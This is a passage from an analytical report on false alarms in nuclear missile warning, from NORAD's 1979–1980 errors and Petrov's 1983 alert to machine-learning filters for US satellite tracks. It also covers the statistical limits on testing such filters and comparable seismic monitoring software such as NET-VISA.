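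According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, or with the fact that nobody called a missile attack conference.

### A faulty chip, 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a chip in the communications equipment began randomly replacing some of those zeros with twos, in different parts of the message and for different command posts.

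At 2:26 a.m., Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

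Hart and Goldwater list three clues that persuaded the command posts the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a plausible attack, and different command posts had received different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared to leave as part of the normal response to such a conference, and took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack.

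The error arose after NORAD had finished analysing its sensor data, but software could still have caught it. NORAD later added a program to check each outgoing message against the information used to create it. It also installed a display so that its staff could see what it was sending to other command posts, which they previously could not. The line test no longer used the format of an attack warning. These were ordinary engineering changes that required no machine learning.

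The search for the fault caused another alarm. On 6 June NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce the error, and succeeded. False missile warnings appeared at the other command posts, and bomber crews started their engines again. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again in tests. He may have meant tests done after 6 June, but the diagnosis was less certain than the familiar story of a 46-cent chip suggests.

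Hart and Goldwater also noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had identified the data as false. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of bad data. Filters raise a similar problem, because software that suppresses a feed once it detects a fault may suppress genuine warnings along with the false ones. The software would be safer if it marked the feed as unreliable and directed officers to a separate one.

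### Sunlight in 1983 and a research rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. US-Soviet relations were very bad at the time. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, and Soviet intelligence was running a programme to score signs that the West was preparing to attack.

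Much of the public story depends on interviews Petrov gave years later. He recalled that the satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, that the ground radars showed nothing, and that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. The usual explanation for the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds towards a satellite at an unusual angle. The designers had tried to avoid this kind of noise by having the satellites view US missile fields from the side, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. This design was generally sensible, and the reflection was a rare exception.

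A learned filter might have distinguished the reflections from a launch, since a missile's plume changes in brightness and position as the missile climbs. But a rare alignment of sun, cloud and satellite could be missing from a new system's training data. Such a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. A model can give a confident score to an unfamiliar input, and the Soviet computer reportedly gave this warning its highest reliability rating.

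Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more missiles relied on knowledge of strategy, which a filter scoring one track at a time would lack. The argument was reasonable, but turning it into a rule would be risky. An opponent who wanted to destroy command centres before the main attack might start with only a few missiles, and a filter that treated small attacks as noise would help that opponent.

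On 25 January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a rocket rising from the direction of Norway. Its early flight resembled that of a missile launched from a US submarine, but it was a research rocket sent to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable equipment for communicating about a nuclear attack, for the first time. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

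Cleaner radar data would have made the rocket easier to see but no less alarming. Better software might have ruled out a Russian target slightly sooner, but the most useful evidence was a launch notice that officials already had. A program that compared tracks with launch notices could have found the match if somebody had entered this one. Otherwise, it might have made things worse by labelling the rocket as unannounced.

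Accounts differ on how close Russia came to launching. Yeltsin's remark has encouraged descriptions of a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war, but some specialists on Russian forces think the episode was much less serious. Petrov's case is similarly uncertain. He had no authority to launch missiles, and any warning he passed on would have gone to more senior officers, who might have rejected it for the same reasons he did.

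### How often alarms went further

The famous cases are a tiny fraction of the events that warning crews had to assess. Hart and Goldwater split their conference counts between 1979 and the first half of 1980:

| Conference | What it meant | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | Crews discussed a harmless detection or a change to a sensor | 1,544 | 2,159 |
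| Missile display conference, possible threat | Crews assessed a detection that might threaten North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | Senior officers joined, and forces took first steps to survive an attack | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | All senior leaders joined, including the president | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to twelve, and conferences on possible threats rose to almost twice their 1979 rate. These increases do not necessarily mean that the sensors had become noisier. Crews held routine conferences whenever they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data, so some of the increase in routine conferences could reflect maintenance.

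Apart from the November 1979 and June 1980 errors, two real objects led to threat assessment conferences. In one case, on 3 October 1979, part of an old rocket in low orbit and about to fall back to Earth registered on a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the news reached William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, who wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought remained.

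This false alarm is one of the better historical cases for improving a filter. NORAD kept the catalogue of objects in orbit, and software could have compared the radar track with it. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that NORAD's computers were too limited to run its most accurate tracking methods on most of the 4,000 or more objects. Better orbital predictions might have helped, although the path of an object about to re-enter the atmosphere is hard to predict with any method.

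The fourth conference followed real Soviet missile launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in March 1980. Early in a flight, the system can calculate only a range of places where the missile might land, which operators call a threat fan. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when officers could see that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom thought calling the conference had been prudent. A filter could have shortened this alarm by narrowing the fan sooner, but it could not safely have discarded the track as just another test.

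Forces were reacting before this conference began. Odom recorded a change in Strategic Air Command's readiness at 21:30, two minutes before the call. A filter that only reduced the number of conferences would therefore leave some of the military response to false alarms unchanged.

Official counts of threat assessment conferences differ slightly, with four in the Senate's count and a fifth, on 6 June 1980, in GAO's. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, says that officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat assessment conference. The memorandum supports the Senate's count, and GAO probably treated two similar alarms as having reached the same level.

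### Loosening a filter in 2023

In February 2023, NORAD began letting more noise through its radar filters. A Chinese surveillance balloon had just crossed the United States and Canada, and the radars were poorly set up to detect such slow objects. This was air defence rather than missile warning, but the choice of threshold was similar.

NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, explained that operators set "velocity gates" on their radars to remove slow objects as clutter, Government Executive (2023) reported. The radars also filter by size and altitude, according to FlightGlobal, and together these filters prevent wildlife and clouds from setting off alerts. A balloon drifts with the wind, so a speed filter can easily remove it too. VanHerck had already acknowledged that NORAD failed to detect earlier Chinese balloons approaching the country.

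After the balloon's flight, NORAD adjusted the gates to show slower objects. US fighters then shot down three unidentified objects, one off Alaska on 10 February, one over Canada's Yukon territory on 11 February and one over Lake Huron on 12 February. According to the Department of Defense press briefing *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera* (2023), ground radar detected the first object the day before a fighter shot it down. The Department of Defense (2023) later described a new radar contact in Canadian airspace on the evening of 11 February.

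The change to the filter settings is well established, but how much it contributed to the shootdowns is unknown because operators were also paying more attention. At a hearing in April, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2023) heard that the Defense Department had disclosed the change. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre and National Security Council Coordinator* (2023) said that closer scrutiny, including enhanced radar, "may at least partly explain" the increase in objects. VanHerck also mentioned a heightened alert to look for them.

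Detecting the objects did not reveal what they were. In CNN's *Adm. John Kirby Gives Briefing On Chinese Spy Balloon* (2023), the White House spokesman John Kirby said there were no indications that the three objects were conducting surveillance, but the government could not rule it out. President Biden later said they were most likely connected to private companies, recreation or research. If he was right, the wider gates let NORAD see harmless objects that had probably been passing overhead for years, and commanders then had to identify them under great political pressure.

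For a designer, the earlier misses matter at least as much as the shootdowns. Operators could not tell from a quiet screen whether the sky was empty or the gates were removing slow objects. They learned about the problem because a balloon large enough to see from the ground crossed the country. Operators of an early warning system cannot count on discovering its misses with so little harm.

### Safeguards or luck

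Officials who investigated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 generally found them reassuring. Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war and said that "the total system worked properly", because people had correctly assessed the machines' errors. Starting bomber engines was a precaution against losing the aircraft on the ground, and launching an attack would have required many further steps, all under senior control. Brown likewise told Carter that the warning system corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously.

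In 1979 and 1980, officers compared the warnings on NORAD's displays with direct sensor feeds, which contradicted the displays within minutes. Rejecting the warnings therefore did not take unusual courage or insight. This safeguard was built into the system and worked repeatedly, but it would be weaker if the same learned filter processed both the sensor feeds and the data behind the displays.

The false alarms worried some officials. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if a false alarm had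 coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. He also thinks officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that parts of the command system were badly designed.

The history of NORAD's test computer supports Sagan. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD staff knew that testing software on the live system was dangerous and asked for a separate computer, but were told there was no money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test centre. People corrected the false warning, as Brown said, but they had also left a known hazard in place until it caused that warning.

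US safeguards also could not control how the Soviet Union reacted to a false alarm. Soviet officers might have detected American bombers preparing for take-off and raised their own alert, which US sensors could then have detected. When journalists asked in 1980 about such a chain reaction, an unnamed defence official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained privately to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

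The number of peaceful outcomes cannot settle the argument. If each of the five alarms in the first table had carried a 10% chance of causing a nuclear launch, there would still have been a 59% chance that all five ended peacefully. Even at 45% each, all five would have ended peacefully about one time in 20. Treating the 147 conferences on possible threats in the same way would rule out any risk much above 2% per conference, but most of those conferences never came near a launch decision, so counting them with the serious alarms makes the record look more reassuring than it is.

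The sample also leaves out the worst possible result. If a false alarm had caused a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write its case history, so the record would contain only harmless endings whether the risk was small or large. Survival alone is therefore poor evidence that the risk was small, although this does not show that it was large.

Secrecy leaves other gaps in the record. The public did not learn of a minor false alert on 28 May 1980 until decades later, and censors removed much of Brown's memorandum to Carter about that spring's alarms. Bruce Blair wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. Much less of the Soviet and Russian record is public. The published cases are therefore better evidence of how errors can happen than of how common each kind is. For example, two of the five famous false alarms came from inside the system, but we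 can't conclude from this that 40% of all false alarms do.

Good safeguards and favourable circumstances both seem to have helped contain these false alarms. Independent data exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, but officers also had time to compare it, and no superpower crisis made an attack seem likely. In 1983 political tensions were much higher, and the outcome depended more on one officer's willingness to distrust his computer.

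## Machine learning that sorts false missile tracks in the United States

The best-documented learned filter for a working missile-warning system is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, which the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed for the US Space Force. It sorts tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose satellites watch for the heat of missile launches. According to Northrop Grumman's *Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, the system consists of satellites in geosynchronous orbit, sensors in highly elliptical orbits, and ground equipment that processes their data. A geosynchronous satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, so it always watches the same region.

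Almost all the published numbers on the filter come from a late-2023 Space Force article by Sodders, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Anita McCorvey, whose unit maintains the older warning satellites and their ground systems, came up with the idea. She and her team entered it in an internal competition and won $3 million towards a total budget of $5.4 million.

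### How the filter sorts tracks

The filter works on tracks formed by the existing ground software. It analyses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time. The team planned to add the filter without disturbing the existing processing. Because it works on finished tracks, it cannot recover a faint launch that the ground software failed to turn into a track.

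The developers used operational logs to build the filter. The logs presumably supply the labels as well as the data, since a log can record whether an event turned out to be a missile. Mistakes in the logs would be hard to find. If operators once dismissed a real missile as clutter and nobody corrected the entry, the program would learn to dismiss similar missiles, and a test against the same logs would score those dismissals as correct.

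John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the filter compares objects with "profiles" based on traits such as speed, shape and altitude. When a country modifies a missile or introduces a new one, engineers add it to the training scenarios. They can do this only after they know something about the weapon, so its first flight may not match any profile.

### What an 80% reduction means

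Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms about launches for every real event. A proof-of-concept study used more than 100,000 real and false tracks. In that study, the filter could have removed 80% of the false tracks without discarding a single real event. Applied to the monthly figures, this would give:

| | Without the filter | With 80% of false tracks removed |
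|---|---|---|
| Tracks a month | 6,500 | About 1,300 |
| Average time between tracks | About 7 minutes | About 34 minutes |
| Real events a month | About 5 | About 5, if the filter loses none |
| False tracks for each real event | 1,200 | 240 |

Operators would have far fewer tracks to check, but nearly all of them would still be false. Passing the filter is weak evidence that a track is real, because real tracks almost always pass and false ones pass a fifth of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of only about 5. That is reasonable for an early filter, which needs a low threshold. Removing 80% of false tracks would also remove about 96% of the chance overlaps between them, since the rate of overlaps is proportional to the square of the alarm rate.

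The figure of about five real events a month looks surprisingly low. Hayes reported that six to 20 missiles are typical for an uneventful shift at the Colorado satellite station. Even with only two shifts a day, that would be at least 360 a month. The Space Force may count only certain launches as real events, or leave out those that its existing software recognises immediately. One of the figures could also be wrong. Reim gives the same ratio of 1,200 to one in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, but may be repeating the official number.

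### How much a test with no misses can prove

A filter can discard no real missile tracks in a test and still have a serious miss rate. If it wrongly discards a fraction *p* of real tracks, the chance that it discards none of *n* independent real tracks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a test with no misses shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

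Only the real tracks count towards *n*, because a false track gives the filter no opportunity to miss a missile. Sodders gives the total number of tracks but not the mix, which makes an enormous difference to the result:

| Possible makeup of the 100,000 tracks | Real tracks | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One real track for every 1,200 false ones | 83 | 3.6% |
| All real events from 12 years, at about five a month | About 780 | 0.4% |
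| The ordinary mix, if there are really 360 missiles a month | About 5,500 | 0.05% |
| Equal numbers of real and false tracks | 50,000 | 0.006% |

The second row uses 12 years because the first geosynchronous SBIRS satellite went into orbit in 2011. The last row is hard to reconcile with the Space Force's ratio. At about five real events a month, collecting 50,000 would take more than 750 years. A balanced sample would have required simulated missiles, many tracks of the same launches, or a much higher rate of real events than the published figures imply.

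In the first row, an upper limit of 3.6% means the filter could lose about two of the roughly 65 real events each year. The third row has a much smaller percentage but assumes many more missiles, so it also allows about two losses a year. Both rows describe about 15 months of ordinary operation, which is too short to rule out an average of two losses a year, even if the filter misses nothing in that time. With 50,000 real tracks, the limit would be about one loss every 250 years.

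These limits also hold only if the developers tested the filter on tracks they had not used to train it. Sodders does not say whether they did. A program can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. The test is also weaker if some tracks are related, for example because three satellites recorded the same launch or a country fired ten identical missiles in one afternoon. Related tracks provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

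Developers can also guarantee zero misses by setting the threshold just below the lowest score given to a real track. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the zero then results from that choice and is not a finding about the filter. The 3/*n* limit still holds if the tracks used to set the threshold were not used in training. The chance that the next real track scores lower than all *n* earlier ones is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 1.2% if there were 83.

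### Real missiles and real attacks

In these figures, "real" means that a missile or rocket was there, not that anyone was attacking the United States. The filter should therefore classify a Soviet-style missile test as real. It could help with alarms like the Soviet one of 1983, but not with the one caused by the Norwegian rocket of 1995, because that rocket was real.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) also argues that software may be good at detecting launches, but that deciding whether one is a genuine threat takes an understanding of the political and military situation. Even a perfect track filter would leave nearly all of that work to people. If there are 65 real launches a year and the yearly chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000, about 65,000 harmless launches would pass through the filter for every attack.

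Developers have no nuclear attack to learn from, so they must take their real tracks from missile tests, space launches and regional wars. An individual missile in an attack might look much like one of these, and the filter would then probably keep it. But an attack could also include weapons that the opponent had never flown in view of the satellites, or unusual flight paths chosen to delay detection. Many missiles launched close together could also cause errors in the software that forms the tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit acknowledges a version of this problem in *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a 2026 request for new software, which says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects".

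The 3/*n* limit doesn't apply to any of these cases because it describes the miss rate for launches like those in the sample. Developers could add another 10,000 ordinary missile tests and still learn very little about an attack designed to look different.

Agahi suggests that another kind of program could detect faulty equipment by looking for unusual patterns in sensor readings. This separate tool would have its own errors, and it would have to monitor the communications equipment as well as the sensors to catch a fault like NORAD's in 1980.

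### Removing doubtful tracks or marking them

The Space Force and Northrop seem to describe different designs. Sodders says the filter should "significantly reduce false events presented to operators", and McCorvey speaks of "eliminating" false tracks. But Stengel says the system will still show operators the tracks that do not look like real missiles, and the operator will decide.

In the first design, about 1,300 tracks a month reach the screen. If the filter mistakenly removes a missile's track, the operator has no chance to notice. In the second, all 6,500 tracks reach the screen, with about 5,200 marked as doubtful. A missile is then missed only if both the software and the operator make a mistake.

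Marking doubtful tracks instead of removing them could keep most of the reduction in work. If operators spent a tenth of the usual time on each marked track, their total workload would fall by 72%, compared with 80% if those tracks were removed. Operators might pay even less attention to marked tracks as they learned that the marks were nearly always right, and marking would then be closer to removal in practice.

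Both accounts could be accurate if doubtful tracks go into a separate list that operators can open, or if the design changed after the Space Force article. Each source also had a reason to emphasize what it did. McCorvey was explaining how the project would save operators' time, while Northrop was selling software to a military that promises to keep people in charge. Stengel said he had "never heard of replacing the human" in this work.

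Operators can sometimes outperform their existing automation. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an official profile of a warning operator, says that she consistently outperformed an automated task, improving the speed and accuracy of missile reports. The profile is weak evidence because it is a commendation that gives no measurements and does not identify the task, but it does show that some crews compare their work with the machine's.

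### Whether the filter entered service

The Space Force expected to accept the filter for operational use by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025 (January to March 2025). Northrop planned to deliver it early that year, and Reim reported that operational use would begin in 2025. There appears to be no public confirmation that it did. In November 2026, Agahi still described the filter only as software that Northrop was developing in 2024.

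A separate SBIRS upgrade from the same period is easy to confuse with this one. On 25 April 2025 the Space Force accepted new mobile ground stations to replace equipment from the 1960s. Space Systems Command, which buys and develops the Space Force's equipment, says the stations provide more detailed and timely missile data.

The lack of an announcement has several possible explanations besides failure. The Space Force may have put the filter into service quietly, delayed it, dropped it, or decided that a new ground system made a filter for the old one unnecessary. The 80% reduction remains a development result, and outsiders have no figures from live operation to check it against.

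### FORGE and the search for fainter signals

A Colorado warning squadron accepted the new ground system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command divides FORGE into a common software platform, command and control, relay ground stations, and the applications that process satellite data. The squadron had accepted the first hardware in April 2024, and the September delivery added the processing applications.

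The official announcements do not mention machine learning, but SciTec, the company that wrote the processing applications, says in a press release that it uses "AI/ML throughout the stack", "dramatically increasing the sensitivity of the system" (SciTec, 2025). It says FORGE can therefore detect more and stealthier threats sooner, and track them for longer.

SciTec should know whether its own software uses machine learning, so that part of the claim is credible. The size of the improvement is less certain because the release gives no measurements. SciTec also had a reason to make its work sound impressive, because it had announced its planned sale to Firefly Aerospace ten days earlier. The Space Force chose SciTec after a 12-month prototype competition and a nine-month "fly-off" between rival programs, so the service must have had some basis for comparing them. Neither announcement gives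 their scores.

SciTec claims greater sensitivity but does not claim fewer false tracks. Software that detects fainter signals will also pick up more faint clutter unless it gets better at telling the two apart. The US military may therefore be using machine learning to find more possible missiles while developing a second program to remove the false ones. Testing either program alone would be incomplete, because the second can only remove false tracks that the first created, and can also discard real ones that the first detected.

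Frequent updates make testing harder. SciTec promised four more major deliveries within 24 months and continuous smaller improvements. It is also developing the common platform further under a $259 million contract, described in Space Systems Command's *USSF strengthens Missile Warning Mission with FORGE Enterprise OPIR solution effort award*. Any change to the early processing can alter the tracks that a later filter receives, creating a distribution shift even if the missiles and satellites stay the same.

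If major updates arrived every six months, live operation at the Space Force's stated rate would provide only about 32 real events between updates. Even if the system missed none of them, testers could show only that its miss rate was below about 9%. Running recorded satellite data through each new version would be a better test because it would cover years of real launches in a short time. But old recordings are less useful when the satellites change too.

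### More satellites and more tracks

The satellites are changing quickly. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which preceded SBIRS, in September 2026. The program's first satellite went into orbit in 1970. Collins (2026) reports in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review* that new satellites for medium orbits should launch from late 2026, with ten more due for delivery from fiscal year 2029.

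The largest increase will be in low orbit. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes congressional auditors on plans for a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites. One purpose is to track hypersonic weapons that current satellites cannot easily detect or follow. A large constellation would also be harder to disable than a few valuable satellites in fixed positions.

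Stengel expects better, more sensitive sensors to produce more false tracks. He is selling software, which may bias his forecast, but Sodders gives the same forecast for the Space Force, which expects additional satellites and world events to increase the number of tracks. If the number rose fivefold, a filter that removed 80% of the false ones would leave operators with about 6,500 tracks a month, the same number as before the increase and the filter.

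More satellites won't necessarily increase the workload in proportion, because several may detect the same patch of sunlit cloud and software can combine their reports. Views from different angles can also show that a bright spot is not moving like a missile. How much this helps will depend on how well the software fuses the sensor data. The Space Force has not published a forecast of the number of tracks.

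A filter trained on SBIRS data may also work poorly with the new satellites. A geosynchronous satellite observes the same region from far away, while one in low orbit passes over quickly and records plumes and clouds from changing angles. A new sensor has no operational logs when it enters service, so developers must begin with simulations or data adapted from other satellites. The filter may be least reliable in the first months, when operators also have the least experience with the sensor's false tracks.

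### Current US plans and promises

The Defense Innovation Unit's 2026 request goes well beyond sorting tracks. Companies had until 24 September to propose software that would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports into a single picture of space and missile threats, and produce alerts with confidence scores. The request covers missile threats in general, but nuclear warning uses the same kinds of data.

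Some of its requirements would help people check the software. Companies must show the reasoning behind an output and the source of its data, and give the government documents for evaluating the models and their training and test data. The record of data sources could expose an error like NORAD's in 1979. But including intelligence reports in the same confidence score could lead commanders to count a political crisis twice.

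The speed requirement is much more precise than the accuracy requirement. New data must affect the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) quotes a demand for "significant speed and accuracy improvements" over existing systems. A company could meet the accuracy requirement by greatly reducing false alarms while missing slightly more launches, unless the evaluators set a separate limit on misses.

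The request also allows different degrees of human control. Alerts could go to an analyst who must act on them, to a person who supervises an automated process and can step in, or directly into that process. The software would send data directly to other machines for command and control. This allows a design in which other systems act on a threat score before anyone has examined it, though it isn't permission for automatic nuclear decisions.

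Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's current AI efforts. They add that some nuclear work continues, for example on the cybersecurity of NC3. The modest budget of False Track Reduction fits this assessment. Methods developed for ordinary military intelligence may therefore reach nuclear warning later, through shared sensors and software.

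Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, told a defence intelligence conference in Florida in August 2026 that AI could detect signs of change long before a human analyst and give leaders more warning, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He also called for combining space sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026) reports his view that controlling information may become as consequential as controlling territory. Correll wanted AI to preserve human judgement and reduce the risk of miscalculation, but GovCIO Media's account gives no error rates or technical standards.

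Correll also said that AI would not replace people for key decisions. That sounds narrower than his command's promise in March 2025, which also covered actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions. A news report of a speech is not enough to show that the policy has changed. The difference matters for a filter that would remove or mark about 170 tracks a day, because few people would call removing or marking one track a key decision.

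## Tests of learned filters on comparable public data

Missile-warning recordings are secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the Space Force's test or check its 80% reduction in false tracks. Researchers have published much more about filters for nuclear-test monitoring, earthquake recordings and meteor detection. Like missile warning, these tasks involve rare events and heavy clutter, and missing a secret nuclear test would be a serious failure.

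### Finding nuclear tests among earthquakes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, and an organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network of stations to detect them. The network includes more than 30 seismic arrays, according to *Seismic noise suppression* (2026). An array is a group of seismometers that together can detect weaker events than any one could alone. Nearly everything the arrays record is natural. Analysts at the organisation's data centre saved 42,782 events in 2013, a year with one known nuclear test.

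At each station, software compares the average signal over a short period with the average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio jumps. It also estimates the direction and strength of the wave. A single detection gives little information about where the wave came from, so network software must work out which detections at different stations belong to the same event. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) explains that this typically takes detections from at least three stations. Analysts then correct the automatic list of events and publish a final bulletin.

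The older network software, Global Association, divides the Earth into a grid and looks for combinations of detections that an event in each cell could explain. Engineers have to tune many of its settings by hand. NET-VISA, which began as a research project in 2009, learns a probability model mainly from events that analysts have reviewed. The model estimates how often events occur in each place, how likely each station is to detect them, how much measured arrival times usually differ from predictions, and how often a station registers a false detection.

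NET-VISA starts by treating every detection as the first wave from a possible event. It then moves detections from one event to another, tries 100 random changes to each event's place, time and magnitude, and keeps the best version. Finally, it drops events with low scores. The score compares the probability that an event caused the detections with the probability that they were false or echoes of earlier waves. The score is in effect a likelihood ratio adjusted for how often events happen in that place.

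Early tests suggested a large reduction in missed events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* puts it at 60%, while Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017), who developed the software at the treaty organisation, reported 40% in preliminary tests there. The data centre later ran both programs on the same detections for 13 months and compared their lists with the final bulletin:

| July 2018 to July 2019 | Global Association | NET-VISA |
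|---|---|---|
| Bulletin events that the program found | 70% | 86% |
| Bulletin events that it missed | 30% | 14% |
| Share of the program's own events with no match in the bulletin | 56% | 53% |

NET-VISA missed 55% fewer events than the older program, but it did not reduce the number of false events analysts had to reject. For every 100 events the older program proposed, NET-VISA proposed about 116. About 55 of the 116 matched the bulletin and 61 did not, compared with 44 and 56 for the older program. Some of the unmatched events were real but too small for the bulletin.

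The bulletin is also an imperfect standard because analysts started from the older program's list, which favoured that program, though by this time they were also looking at NET-VISA's extra events. A separate test on 2013 data avoided this problem by using events that seismologists had independently located to within 5 km. NET-VISA found more of them than either the older program or the analysts.

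Analysts still have a lot to correct. They adjust arrival times, add stations that the software left out and reject false events. They also separate earthquakes that the software has merged and rejoin the parts of a large earthquake that it has split, an error much like a "double release" in missile warning. In one trial, analysts examined 116 events that NET-VISA had found in three days of data but earlier reviews had not. They accepted 42 as real events that the earlier reviews had missed.

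Since January 2018, analysts have used NET-VISA as an additional scanner after they review the older program's list. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, Ali, Qorbani and colleagues compared three periods of 1,200 days and found that analysts saved 4.6% more events, an average of seven extra a day, once they had the new scanner. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but the older program's list shrank slightly over the same period, so a rise in earthquakes is an unlikely explanation.

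The treaty organisation has been slow to replace its older program, Global Association, with NET-VISA. In June 2023, the conference talk *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* still described NET-VISA as under development. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026) says that Global Association produces the automatic list and that about 60% of bulletin events start from it, though this may reflect the system as it was in 2020. The organisation has some reason for caution, because *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association* found that NET-VISA was generally better but missed some events that the older program detected.

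The bulletin's rules also remove some events that analysts have already accepted. An event must have good enough detections at enough stations, a requirement partly meant to limit the workload. The share of accepted events that failed this requirement rose from 4% in 2002 to 26% in 2022, after the network had grown. Missile-warning officials could face the same problem if they keep an old reporting rule while new satellites bring better sensors.

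### Cleaning the recording itself

A denoiser changes the recording itself, before the station software makes the detections that NET-VISA works with. Seismologists have traditionally removed noise by filtering out certain frequencies, but *Deep Learning Denoising Applied to Regional Distance Seismic Data in Utah* (Tibi, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is less effective when the noise and the earthquake share frequencies.

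*Seismic Signal Denoising and Decomposition Using Deep Neural Networks* (Zhu, Mousavi and Beroza, 2018) introduced DeepDenoiser. The program first measures how strong each frequency is at each moment, producing a grid of time against frequency. A neural network then estimates how much of each cell is earthquake signal (the signal mask) and how much is noise (the noise mask). The program multiplies the grid by the signal mask and converts the result back into a waveform.

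Training such a network requires noisy recordings for which the clean signal is known. Developers can make them by adding recorded noise to a clean earthquake recording. Tibi's group built more than 9,000 test waveforms this way from the Utah earthquake network's recordings. Their denoiser improved the signal-to-noise ratio by about 5 decibels on average, which makes the signal's amplitude roughly 1.8 times as large relative to the noise.

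Tibi, Young and Porritt later tested a neural network, a wavelet method and ordinary frequency filtering on the same data, in *Comparative Study of the Performance of Seismic Waveform Denoising Methods*. For all three methods, output quality depended on the input's signal-to-noise ratio. The benefit of frequency filtering fell quickly as the input became noisier. A denoiser may therefore be least reliable on the faint signals that most need cleaning.

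A better signal-to-noise ratio doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed or false events. In one published example, wavelet filtering raised the ratio from about 0 to 42 decibels. But the ratio compares the earthquake wave with the noise just before it arrives, so a program could score very well by silencing that noise, even if it also distorted the wave. Researchers therefore compare the shape and amplitude of the cleaned waveform with the original. It is also uncertain how well these filters work in other places. A related denoiser's developers called its use outside Utah a key open question.

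### How a denoiser can erase or invent a feature

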